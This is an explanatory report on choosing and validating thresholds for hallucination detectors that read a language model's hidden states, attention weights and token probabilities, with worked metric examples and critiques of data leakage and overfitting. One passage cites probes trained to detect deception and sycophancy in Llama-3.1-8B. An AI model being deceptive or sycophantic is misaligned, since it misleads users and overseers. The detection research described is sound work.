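# Setting and validating thresholds for hallucination detectors that read a model's internal signals

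## How a detector turns internal signals into a verdict

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it reads well but is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. A hallucination detector is a separate, usually much smaller program that gives each answer a numerical score and flags the answer when the score passes a fixed threshold.

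Many detectors look the answer up in other sources, or put the same question to the model several times and compare the replies. Others use internal signals, quantities that the model computes anyway as it writes, so they need little extra computation. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of detectors and benchmarks, points out that these methods need an open model and are often tied to one architecture, layer or checkpoint. They also have several settings that someone has to choose, and a reported detection result depends on those settings as well as on the signal.

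### What counts as a hallucination

The simplest kind of hallucination is a factual error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) divides such errors into factual contradictions, which conflict with the record as this one does, and factual fabrications, which describe a person, book or court case that never existed.

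An answer can also depart from a source that the user supplied. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company missed analysts' revenue forecast, and the model's summary states that the company beat it. A reader can spot this mistake from the article alone. But a sentence may be correct yet absent from the source, as Belikova and Rykov note, or faithful to a source that is itself wrong. For example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues expect a summarisation researcher to call that a hallucination and a researcher who works on open questions to disagree.

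A model can make a mistake partway through its reasoning. Suppose it is asked how many pencils remain when someone with three boxes of twelve gives away six. It writes that three times twelve is 38, then that 38 minus six is 32. The subtraction is correct, but the earlier multiplication error makes the answer wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines such errors as ones where the output still looks logically valid, which makes them hard to spot. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) therefore label individual steps and count every step after the first error as incorrect, because each one builds on it.

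Benchmarks, the labelled datasets on which researchers test detectors, classify these cases differently. For the Arabic question set *HalluScore* (2026), Alansari and Luqman define a hallucination as an unsupported real-world fact and count any other incorrect output as an error, so hallucinations are a subset of errors. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves out questions that a model refuses to answer. Whatever the labels measure, each answer is labelled 1 for hallucination or 0 for none, and the detector has to predict that label.

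### Three internal signals

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Tokens exchange information through attention, whose weights set how much each token draws on each earlier one. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Hidden states, attention weights and token probabilities are the three internal signals. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) records all three from a single pass through the model.

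Token probabilities take the least processing to turn into a score. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses the average negative log-probability as one of its baselines. This is the logarithm of each answer token's probability, with the sign changed, averaged over the answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.34, and lower probabilities give a higher score. Alansari and colleagues also score the least certain moment in the answer, by taking the probability of the most likely next token at each step and keeping the lowest value.

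A token can be improbable merely because it is rare. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) multiplied the token probabilities of whole sentences and found that the false statement "Vaduz is a city in Belgium" was about twenty thousand times more probable than the true statement "Triesenberg is a city in Liechtenstein". Triesenberg is a much more obscure place. They concluded that raw sentence probability can help to choose between two similar sentences but cannot be used to judge one sentence alone.

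Attention takes more steps to turn into a score, because a model has many attention heads, parallel units that each produce their own set of weights. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each head's weights are from an even spread over the T tokens it can attend to. Here the divergence reduces to log T − H, where H is the entropy of the weights. With four tokens, it ranges from 0 when the weight is spread evenly to log 4, or about 1.39, when all the weight is on one token. Averaging over the answer's tokens gives one number per head, and a logistic regression learns a coefficient for each head and combines the numbers into one score. The regression needs labelled examples because the coefficients would be hard to set by intuition. Evenly spread attention may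 mean that the model has nothing reliable to draw on, but van Dijk also expects hallucinations where attention is concentrated on misleading tokens.

### The linear probe

For hidden states the standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from a hidden state whether the answer is a hallucination. The usual version is linear. Pick one layer and one token, and call the hidden state there h. In the form that Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use, the score is

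p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single number called the bias. The dot product w · h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. Adding the bias shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. For example, if a hidden state had only three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), with w = (1.2, 0.4, 0.3) and b = −0.5, the dot product would be 0.8, adding the bias would give 0.3, and the sigmoid would turn that into a score of about 0.57.

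Training finds the w and b that give high scores to the hallucinations in a set of labelled answers and low scores to the rest. The standard penalty is the cross-entropy, −log p for a hallucination and −log(1 − p) for a correct answer, which penalizes a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. The language model does not change. A probe on hidden states of length d has d + 1 numbers to learn, or 4,097 for OPT-6.7b, the 2022 model that Azaria and Mitchell examined. Their classifier was a small neural network with several layers, but many later studies used logistic regression, the formula above.

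### The choices behind a reported result

A detector's designers must choose which layer to read. Azaria and Mitchell tried five of the 32 layers in OPT-6.7b. The 20th did best on sentences they built from templates, and the 28th did best on sentences the model generated. Mrykhin and Malykh used labelled data to choose the layer, and Obeso and colleagues fixed it in advance at 95% of the model's depth.

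The designer of a detector must also choose which tokens to read. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of South Carolina?" with a long reply that mentions Columbia near the start and then discusses museums and universities. Luo and colleagues focus on the word "Columbia", the exact answer. Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), tested four positions: the token before the exact answer, its first and last tokens, and the one after it. Obeso and colleagues score every token and give each name or date the highest score among its tokens, because only part of a phrase may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". Alvarez and Baheri average the hidden states over a whole reasoning step. Papers do not always report this choice. When Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the work of Azaria and Mitchell in *Are the Hidden States Hiding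 Something?*, they had to read the code to learn that the probe used the last token.

One of the classifier's settings limits how large its weights can grow, which keeps it from relying too heavily on quirks of its training examples. Mrykhin and Malykh use their software's default (C = 1.0, where a smaller C means a tighter limit). Van Dijk uses a lasso penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so keeps only some of the attention heads.

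Papers differ on what a high score means, which can cause confusion. It often means "probably a hallucination", as it does for Obeso and colleagues, but for Azaria and Mitchell it means "probably true" and for van Dijk "probably correct". A reader who applies one paper's threshold to another paper's detector without checking the score's direction may flag the answers the detector rates as probably correct.

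The last step is to turn the score into a verdict by applying a threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares the score to a forecast chance of rain and the verdict to the decision whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold is 0.5, which may not suit a particular detector. Azaria and Mitchell tested their last-layer probe on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, and at the default threshold it gave the right verdict 62% of the time. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, which averaged 0.87. This raised accuracy on the remaining sentences to 71%, with no change to the probe or the hidden states. Servedio and colleagues saw the same gain in their reproduction, from 64% to 73%.

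### Ten answers and one threshold

A made-up example shows what the usual measures count. A detector has scored ten answers, four of which are hallucinations. A high score means an answer is probably a hallucination, and the threshold is 0.6.

| Answer | Score | Truth | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | hallucination | flag | caught |
| 2 | 0.88 | hallucination | flag | caught |
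| 3 | 0.81 | correct | flag | false alarm |
| 4 | 0.72 | hallucination | flag | caught |
| 5 | 0.64 | correct | flag | false alarm |
| 6 | 0.47 | correct | pass | rightly passed |
| 7 | 0.41 | hallucination | pass | missed |
| 8 | 0.30 | correct | pass | rightly passed |
| 9 | 0.18 | correct | pass | rightly passed |
| 10 | 0.07 | correct | pass | rightly passed |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags (three of four, or 0.75). The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags (two of six, or 0.33). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations (three of five, or 0.60). The base rate is the share of all answers that are hallucinations (four of ten, or 0.40).

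Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same detector, with the same two error rates, checks 1,000 answers of which only 100 are hallucinations, it flags 75 of the hallucinations and 300 of the 900 correct answers. Precision falls from 0.60 to 0.20, so four in five flags are now false alarms.

A lower threshold would catch answer 7 but add another false alarm, while a higher one would avoid flagging answer 5. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate hallucinations from correct answers across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores above a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The ten answers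 make 24 pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer, and the hallucination scores higher in 20 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. The detector still needs a threshold to flag answers.

Reversing the direction of these scores changes the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.17. If the labels are reversed too, so that correct answers count as positives, as they do for van Dijk, the AUROC stays at 0.83. But the true-positive rate is then the share of correct answers that pass, 0.67, rather than the share of hallucinations the detector catches.

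A score between 0 and 1 may not be a calibrated probability. As scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* defines the term, about 80% of the cases with a score near 0.8 should turn out positive. The five flagged answers have an average score of 0.80, but only 60% of them are hallucinations, so this detector looks overconfident, though five answers are too few to be sure. A common fix is to pass the scores through a second sigmoid fitted to labelled examples. This leaves the order of the answers and the AUROC unchanged, but the threshold has to be adjusted to match the new scores.

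### Which examples, and how many

All of these figures overstate a detector's performance if they come from the examples used to build it. To avoid this, researchers can divide the labelled answers into four sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the bias, the validation set to compare options such as different layers, and the calibration set only to fix the threshold or adjust the scores. They use the test set once, to report the result, and never to make a choice. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, Mrykhin and Malykh train on 10,000 answers, choose the layer on 1,000 and report on 17,944. The separation is lost if researchers tune the threshold on the training data, which the scikit-learn guide warns against, or adjust settings until the test result looks good. The second mistake lets knowledge of the test set leak into the model, according to scikit-learn's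 *Cross-validation*.

The number of examples matters at each of these stages. A probe with more weights than training examples can nearly always find a direction that separates them, but the separation may be due to chance, in which case it will not hold on new answers. A threshold depends on the few scores near it, so in a small set one odd or mislabelled answer can shift it a lot. The same is true of the rates in the final report. The size of the rarer group often matters most, so a large set with very few hallucinations provides little information about catching them.

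Labels cost money, however, and researchers disagree about how many a detector needs and how to use them. Some think a few dozen labelled examples are enough to choose a layer and set a threshold. Others think a detector needs a full labelled set from the same model and task it will run on. A third group wants to set the threshold with a procedure that guarantees a limit on some error rate. Still others would compare detectors without a threshold, looking only at how well each one ranks the answers.

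## The case for a few dozen labelled examples

People who think a few dozen labels are enough start from how much work it takes to get more. Someone has to check each answer against a reference, and the labels describe one model's answers on one task. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues point out in *Beyond Token Probes* (2025) that each new model or task therefore needs a newly annotated dataset, which can be impractical to produce.

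They also argue that some signals separate good answers from bad ones so sharply that extra labels would add little. The effect size measures this separation as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, and statisticians call 0.8 large. Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, reports effect sizes of 2.1 to 3.3 for numbers that seven models compute while reading valid and invalid mathematical proofs. If two groups of scores follow bell curves three standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them classifies about 93% of scores correctly. Estimating that midpoint from 25 answers of each kind will typically put it off by 0.14 standard deviations, which lowers accuracy by about a fifth of a percentage point.

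A threshold is also a single number, so it has little room to fit chance patterns. Suppose a detector gives random scores to 80 answers, 50 correct and 30 hallucinated. Accepting every answer gives 62.5% accuracy, and choosing the best threshold using all 80 labels raises that to only about 64% on average. This argument is weaker if the same labels are also used to choose a layer, because each extra option is another chance to get a good result by luck.

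### A steering vector trained on 32 labels

Some researchers try to train the detector itself on a few dozen labels. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, argue that training a model to predict the next word shapes its hidden states for fluency, so true and false answers overlap in them. They push the two groups apart with the Truthfulness Separator Vector, a list of about 4,000 numbers.

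The model first answers a question as usual. The detector then passes the question and answer through the model again and, at one layer, adds λv to every token's hidden state, where v is the learned vector and λ sets its strength. The later layers process the shifted states, and the model's weights stay the same. Park and colleagues got the best results by adding the vector in the early-middle layers, roughly the 4th to the 10th of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

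The detector reads the last token's hidden state at the final layer and scales it to length 1. Call the result r. It compares r with two reference directions, μ_T for truthful answers and μ_H for hallucinated ones, and gives the answer the score

S = exp(κ μ_T · r) / (exp(κ μ_T · r) + exp(κ μ_H · r)).

The constant κ sets how sharply the score reacts to a difference between the two dot products. If κ were 10 and the dot products were 0.6 and 0.4, the score would be 0.88. A high score means the answer is probably truthful, the reverse of this report's convention. Training adjusts v so that the 32 labelled answers get the right scores, and each reference direction follows the running average of its group.

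Next, the method uses unlabelled answers, which any deployed model produces in large numbers. It gives them provisional labels, or pseudo-labels, using optimal transport. This calculation matches each answer to the nearer reference direction as far as possible, while keeping the overall share of hallucinations equal to the share among the labelled examples. The method then selects the 128 answers whose pseudo-labels agree best with the detector's own predictions, adds them to the labelled set and trains again.

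Park and colleagues compared this with the same method trained on full labels, and with Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, also trained on full labels. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Vector, few labels | Vector, all labels | Azaria and Mitchell, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 32 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 78.2 |
| TriviaQA | 64 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
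| SciQ | 64 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| NQ Open | 64 | 76.1 | 78.0 | 62.8 |

The 1.3-point gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is the smallest in the table. It is also the easiest to close, because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions and full supervision requires about 500 labelled answers. On a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the gap on TriviaQA was 4.4 points, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier with full labels beat the few-label vector by 82.0 to 79.8.

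Most of the performance came from the vector and the labelled examples. On TruthfulQA, the reference directions alone scored 52.2, close to guessing. Adding the vector raised the score to 80.9, and adding the unlabelled answers raised it another 3.3 points. Of the 128 pseudo-labels, 95.3% were right, but keeping 512 lowered their accuracy to 81.8%. Results were clearly worse with only eight labelled examples.

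The figure of 32 labels leaves out the 100 question-answer pairs that Park and colleagues set aside for validation. Choosing settings by AUROC requires labels for those too, so the total is 132. A sample of 32 also gives only a rough estimate of the share of answers that are hallucinated. If 12 of the 32 were hallucinated, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 55%, but the pseudo-labelling step would use 37.5% as if it were correct.

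Park and colleagues report AUROC, so their results show that a few dozen labels can train a detector that ranks well, but not that the same labels can set a reliable threshold.

### Borrowing detectors from other datasets

A team may have few labels for a new task but plenty for older ones. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaST, which combines detectors trained on older datasets with one trained on a small number of labels from the new dataset.

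The method asks the model each question in three wordings and collects five answers to each. For every question that produced both right and wrong answers, it averages the hidden states of each group and subtracts one average from the other. The subtraction removes much of what the answers share, such as their topic. A principal component analysis then finds the few directions along which these differences vary most, and a logistic regression learns to separate right from wrong answers along those directions. The regression has far fewer weights to learn than a probe on the full hidden state would.

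AdaST trains one detector on each source dataset and one on the target. The final score is a weighted average of the detectors' standardised scores plus a constant, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The target detector would look unfairly good on the examples it was trained on, so AdaST splits the target questions into three parts, trains the target detector on two, scores the third, and repeats until every part has been scored. It uses only these held-out scores to set the weights. Li and colleagues also choose the layer from source data alone, so that choice uses no target labels and cannot leak information from the target test set.

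They tested AdaST on six question-answering datasets, taking each in turn as the target, and on judging steps of mathematical reasoning in seven subjects. They used five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. With labels for 25 target questions, AdaST's average AUROC on the question-answering datasets was 81.0, compared with 74.2 for the target detector alone. With 50 questions, the averages were 81.7 and 77.3. On reasoning steps, AdaST gained 8.4 points over the target detector with 25 labelled examples. With 50, its AUROC was 89.8 compared with 85.5, and with 100 it was 90.2 compared with 87.6.

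TriviaQA and the mathematics subject "counting and probability" show how the benefit shrinks as target labels accumulate:

| Target questions with labels | TriviaQA, target only | TriviaQA, AdaST | Counting and probability, target only | Counting and probability, AdaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 79.5 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 89.2 |
| 50 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 89.3 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 87.7 | 89.4 |
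| All | 86.0 | 86.1 | 89.0 | 89.8 |

On TriviaQA, using 25 labelled questions and borrowing from other datasets gave better results than using 100 labelled questions alone. It still fell 2.2 points short of a detector trained on the full set.

Each question comes with 15 answers, so 25 questions require 375 labelled answers. Li and colleagues labelled the answers automatically with BLEURT, a program that compares an answer with reference answers, as did Park and colleagues. A team that needs people to judge each answer would have much more work than "25 labels" suggests. The source datasets also need full labels for answers from the same model, so the method saves work when the task changes but much less when the model does.

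Some of the gain from borrowing may come from the weakness of the original detector. When Li and colleagues replaced their hidden-state detector with one based on a few statistics of the attention weights, borrowing added only about 1.6 points at the 25-question budget. A detector with few parameters to learn benefits less from borrowing, which supports the case for simple signals.

### One number from the attention weights

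The simplest proposal uses no trained classifier. Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treats the tokens of a text as points in a network and the attention between them as links. A detector needs only one number describing the whole network and a threshold for that number.

To build the network for one layer, Noël averages the attention weight from token i to token j with the weight from j to i, which gives each pair a single link strength. A weighted average over the attention heads then combines their networks into one, with link strengths in a table W. Noël then computes the Laplacian, L = D − W, where D is a table with each token's total link strength on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, and the second smallest, called the Fiedler value, measures how well connected the network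 is.

In a network of four tokens, the Fiedler value is 1 if every two tokens are joined by a link of strength 0.25. If the tokens form two pairs with no links between them, the value is 0 because the network has split in two. Adding weak links of strength 0.05 between the pairs raises it to 0.2.

The detector takes the Fiedler value f at the last layer and converts it into a z-score,

z = (f − μ) / σ,

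where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for factual statements. It flags a statement if z is greater than a threshold τ. If factual statements averaged 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a statement with a value of 0.87 would have a z-score of 2. The rule rests on the idea that a model forces too much coherence onto a false statement, so its attention network becomes too well connected.

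### What 80 test statements can show

Noël tested the rule on 80 statements, 50 factual and 30 hallucinated, and reports 88.75% accuracy (71 correct). A baseline based on perplexity, which rises as a text's tokens become less probable, reached 75% (60 correct). A method that compares repeated answers reached 65% (52 correct), only two more correct answers than the 50 (62.5%) from calling every statement factual.

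A different set of 80 statements would have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true accuracies that fit the data. For an observed accuracy p on n answers, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is now a constant, 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8875 and n = 80, the interval runs from about 80% to 94%. The same formula gives 65% to 83% for perplexity. The two ranges overlap slightly, although a comparison of the two detectors statement by statement could settle the matter better than two separate intervals. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of n, so narrowing it to about three points either side would take more than 400 statements.

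Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed hallucinations from false alarms. If all nine errors were missed hallucinations, the detector caught 70% of the hallucinations and raised no false alarms. If all nine were false alarms, it caught every hallucination and wrongly flagged 18% of the factual statements. Noël reports neither rate. Even if the share of hallucinations caught were reported, it would be imprecise because there were only 30 of them. Catching 27, for example, would give an interval from 74% to 97%.

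A more serious problem is how the thresholds were chosen. The detector uses a different threshold τ for each subject area, which Noël describes as optimised per domain. The paper doesn't give the number of domains or describe separate data for choosing the thresholds, so the 80 test statements may have been used both to choose and to test them. This would inflate accuracy more with several thresholds than with one. Suppose the 80 statements fell into ten domains, each with five factual statements and three hallucinations, and the scores were random. Choosing the best threshold within each domain would give about 71% accuracy on average, compared with 64% for a single threshold. Luck of this size cannot explain the detector's 88.75% accuracy, but it could explain much of its lead over simpler methods.

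The paper's other measurements also fit poorly with that figure. For GPT-2, semantic errors (false statements that are otherwise coherent) raised the average Fiedler value from 0.77 to 0.81, an effect size of 0.42. If the values followed bell curves, that would give an AUROC of about 0.62, and the best single threshold would reach about 64% accuracy on 50 factual statements and 30 such errors. Contradictions such as "two plus two equals seven" disturbed the network more, so the accuracy depends on how many of the 30 errors were contradictions. Noël does not report the mix of errors or the model used in the test.

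### The signal changes direction

The rule flags high Fiedler values, which is the right direction for the three small GPT-2 models on which Noël developed it. The same paper also measured semantic errors in three newer models:

| Model | Factual statements | Semantic errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.79 | +0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.81 | +0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.77 | 0.83 | +0.06 |
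| Phi-3 Mini | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

In the newer models, errors lower the value. Qwen2.5-7B has by far the largest gap, with an effect size of 2.35, yet the original rule would miss nearly all of its errors. The rule flags only high scores, while a typical error has a z-score of about −2, given the reported standard deviation of 0.31. Any flags it raised would fall mostly on factual statements. A rule that flagged low values would work well on Qwen2.5-7B but fail on GPT-2.

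A user could find the right direction by labelling a few dozen answers, but only if the signal is strong. If the user labels 25 factual statements and 25 errors and compares the averages, the comparison will almost certainly point the right way for Qwen2.5-7B. At the effect sizes Noël reports for the other two newer models, it would point the wrong way by chance about 6% of the time for Llama-3.2-1B and 23% of the time for Phi-3 Mini. The user therefore has to know that the signal is strong before relying on so few labels.

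### Larger tests in 2026

Noël followed this work with two larger studies. In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël (2026) tested 1,000 tool calls from each of three models. A tool call is an instruction to other software, such as a request to transfer money. The call is hallucinated when the model invents a function or fills in a wrong value, which happened in 20% to 22% of the calls. Noël used the Fiedler value and three related measures at every layer, set thresholds by trying a range of values on 50 to 100 held-out calls, and advised users to repeat this for each new model or set of tools.

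In the headline result, a single number from layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls (98.2%). Its precision was only 23.6%, because it flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging every call would have caught all 217 with a precision of 21.7%. The AUROC was 0.541, barely better than guessing. A combination of five numbers gave a useful signal on Mistral-7B, with an AUROC of 0.900. It caught 82.1% of the hallucinations with 60.5% precision, about three times the base rate.

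The reported counts also cover every hallucination among the 1,000 calls. Noël does not specify whether the calibration calls came from outside the 1,000. If they did not, the results include calls that were used to set the thresholds.

The proof study, *Geometry of Reason*, is more careful about thresholds. It covers 454 formal proofs of competition problems and seven models. Originally 154 of the proofs were valid, all written by people, and 300 were invalid, all written by models. Noël reports accuracy under three protocols. The first chooses the threshold and reports the accuracy on the same proofs. The second splits the proofs 60/20/20, chooses the threshold on the 91 or so validation proofs, and reports once on a test set of the same size. The third is nested cross-validation. It divides the proofs into five parts and holds out one at a time. Within the other four, about 363 proofs,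 it selects the measure, the layer and the threshold by a further round of splitting, and then scores the held-out part. These are the accuracies, in percent, for six of the models:

| Model | All data | Validation set | Test set | Nested cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95.6 | 80.2 | 78.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.9 | 86.8 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 86.8 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
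| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.9 | 85.7 | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93.4 | 84.6 | 75.8 | 84.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.9 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 83.9 |

Accuracy fell from the validation set to the test set for all seven models, by 1 to 9 points, which is the most direct evidence on small calibration sets. The models probably shared the same split, so the test proofs may have been harder for all of them, but a rule with little to overfit should not lose this much accuracy so consistently.

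Noël attributes the gap between the first protocol and nested cross-validation to calibration rather than overfitting, because the classifier has only one parameter. But the rule also requires choosing a measure, a layer and a direction, and Noël's statistical checks for one model covered 160 combinations of measure and layer. Nested cross-validation uses several hundred labelled proofs from the same collection, so it does not represent a user without labels from the target task, as Noël suggests it does. Even with those labels, accuracy stayed at or below 85.9%.

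When the detector rated a proof as valid but the proof checker had rejected it, Noël examined the proof and often relabelled it as valid, on the grounds that a timeout or missing import does not make the reasoning wrong. This changed 33 to 51 of the detector's mistakes per model into correct verdicts, which raised its accuracy on the 454 proofs by 7 to 11 points. Two independent raters later examined 51 of the relabelled proofs, and by Noël's count 64.8% had failed only on technical grounds. In 13.7% of them, the model had admitted that it could not complete the proof.

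The best result with few labels comes from the same study. With 50 labelled proofs, a single measure on Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.949 for a linear probe trained on 363 proofs and 0.923 for the same measure without any labels. Choosing a threshold cannot change AUROC, so the 50 labels must also have been used to choose something else, such as the layer. When Noël used the measure to rank 16 candidate proofs for each problem, it ranked a correct proof first 34.2% of the time, against 29.8% for the model's own token probabilities. But the token probabilities, which need no labels or choice of layer, had a higher AUROC than the measure, 0.979 against 0.962.

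## The case for a full labelled set from the same model and task

Many researchers fit and check a detector on hundreds or thousands of labelled answers from the same model and kind of question it will be used on. They argue that a probe's weights and scores mean little on other models or tasks.

A probe's weights describe a direction in one model's hidden states. OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7B both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one would run on the other without an error. But the two models learned their coordinates separately, so there is no reason to expect the transferred probe to do better than guessing. The best layer also differs between models. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results on unseen topics from the 20th of 32 layers in OPT-6.7b and from the 16th in Llama-2-7B. For hallucinated tool calls, the best layer in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026)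 was the 21st in Qwen3-4B and the 31st in Llama-xLAM-2-8B. The best layer can also change with the task. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for three other behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B and chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes requests.

The scale of the scores also depends on the training data. In logistic regression, the bias b partly reflects the base rate of the training set. Suppose half the training answers were hallucinations, but only one answer in ten is a hallucination when the detector is in use. If nothing else changes, an answer that scores 0.5 has a 10% chance of being a hallucination. Bajwa and Poesio argue that thresholds are not comparable between training methods or datasets.

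### The procedure

1. Run the model on questions like those it will face, with the same prompt format and settings, and save its answers and hidden states.
2. Label every answer.
3. Group answers that share a question, a template or a source, and assign whole groups to the training, validation and test sets.
4. On the training set, fit one probe for each combination of layer, token position and regularisation strength.
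5. Compare the probes on the validation set and keep the best.
6. Set the threshold on the validation set, or on a separate calibration set if there are enough answers.
7. Freeze the layer, the position, the weights and the threshold.
8. Run the frozen detector once on the test set, and report bootstrap intervals and the spread over several random seeds.

The settings in step 1 include details that are easy to overlook. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that added the start-of-text marker twice before each Mistral-7B prompt. The probe's AUROC was 0.534, close to guessing. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUROC and the best layer.

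### Keeping related answers together

Researchers often collect several answers to each question and then split the answers at random, so the same question can appear in both the training and test sets. A probe can then do well on the test set by recognising questions it has already seen. With ten answers per question and a quarter of all answers in the test set, a question stays on one side of the split with probability 0.75¹⁰ + 0.25¹⁰, or about 5.6%, and the other 94.4% of questions appear in both sets. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) gives this calculation and reports an overlap of 92.6% to 95.7% in its own data. The code for HARP, an earlier detector, splits answers this way.

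Leakage between training and test data can greatly inflate a probe's measured accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which of two replies people prefer. Its dataset contained every pair twice, the second time with all the signs reversed, so a random split put mirror images of test rows into the training set. Accuracy was 84.5% with that split, but fell to between 56.5% and 61.5% when both copies of each pair were kept on the same side.

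Leakage can also lower measured accuracy. The dataset NQ-Swap contains pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. If one example is in the training set and its partner is in the test set, the probe tends to give the partner the same label, which is wrong. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4% when pairs were split between training and test, and 56% when they were kept together. A researcher who used the split-pair results to choose a layer would be comparing how strongly each layer confuses near-copies.

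Finding the groups can take a lot of work. For *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of 605 questions, the researchers searched for questions that differ only in a name, such as questions asking for the time zones of three different counties, and for chains in which one question's answer is the subject of the next. They found that 412 questions belonged to a group of two or more, and two people had to settle 58 doubtful cases.

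### Choosing a probe

A full search over 32 layers, four regularisation strengths and two token positions compares 256 probes. The two positions, which Mrykhin and Malykh consider, are just before the answer starts and at its end. Some researchers narrow the search in advance. *PARALLAX* (2026) probes only four layers, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, and uses five-fold cross-validation to choose the regularisation parameter C from four values between 0.001 and 1. *Grounding Probes* (2026) keeps the default C of 1.0. It also rescales each number in the hidden state by its mean and standard deviation in the training set, which keeps information about the test set out of the probe.

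Bajwa and Poesio choose the layer without a separate validation set. They divide the training data into five parts, keep both members of each pair in the same part, and take the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. For deception, every layer from the 11th to the 20th reached at least 0.996, so the choice among them hardly mattered. Where layers differ more, the best score in a large search is partly due to luck, and a later section examines how much.

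### Five rules for the threshold

Each rule flags an answer when its score is above t. TP, FP and FN are the numbers of hallucinations caught, false alarms and missed hallucinations on the validation set.

| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Fixed | t = 0.5 |
| Youden's J | the t that maximises J = TPR − FPR |
| Best F1 | the t that maximises F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) |
| Target false-positive rate α | the lowest t with FPR ≤ α |
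| Cost | t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) |

The guide to *ThresholdROC*, an R package, lists J and a target error rate as the standard methods. Hwang, Hung and colleagues describe a method closely related to J that picks the threshold whose point on the ROC curve is nearest the ideal corner, where TPR is 1 and FPR is 0. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does not count the correct answers that the detector passes.

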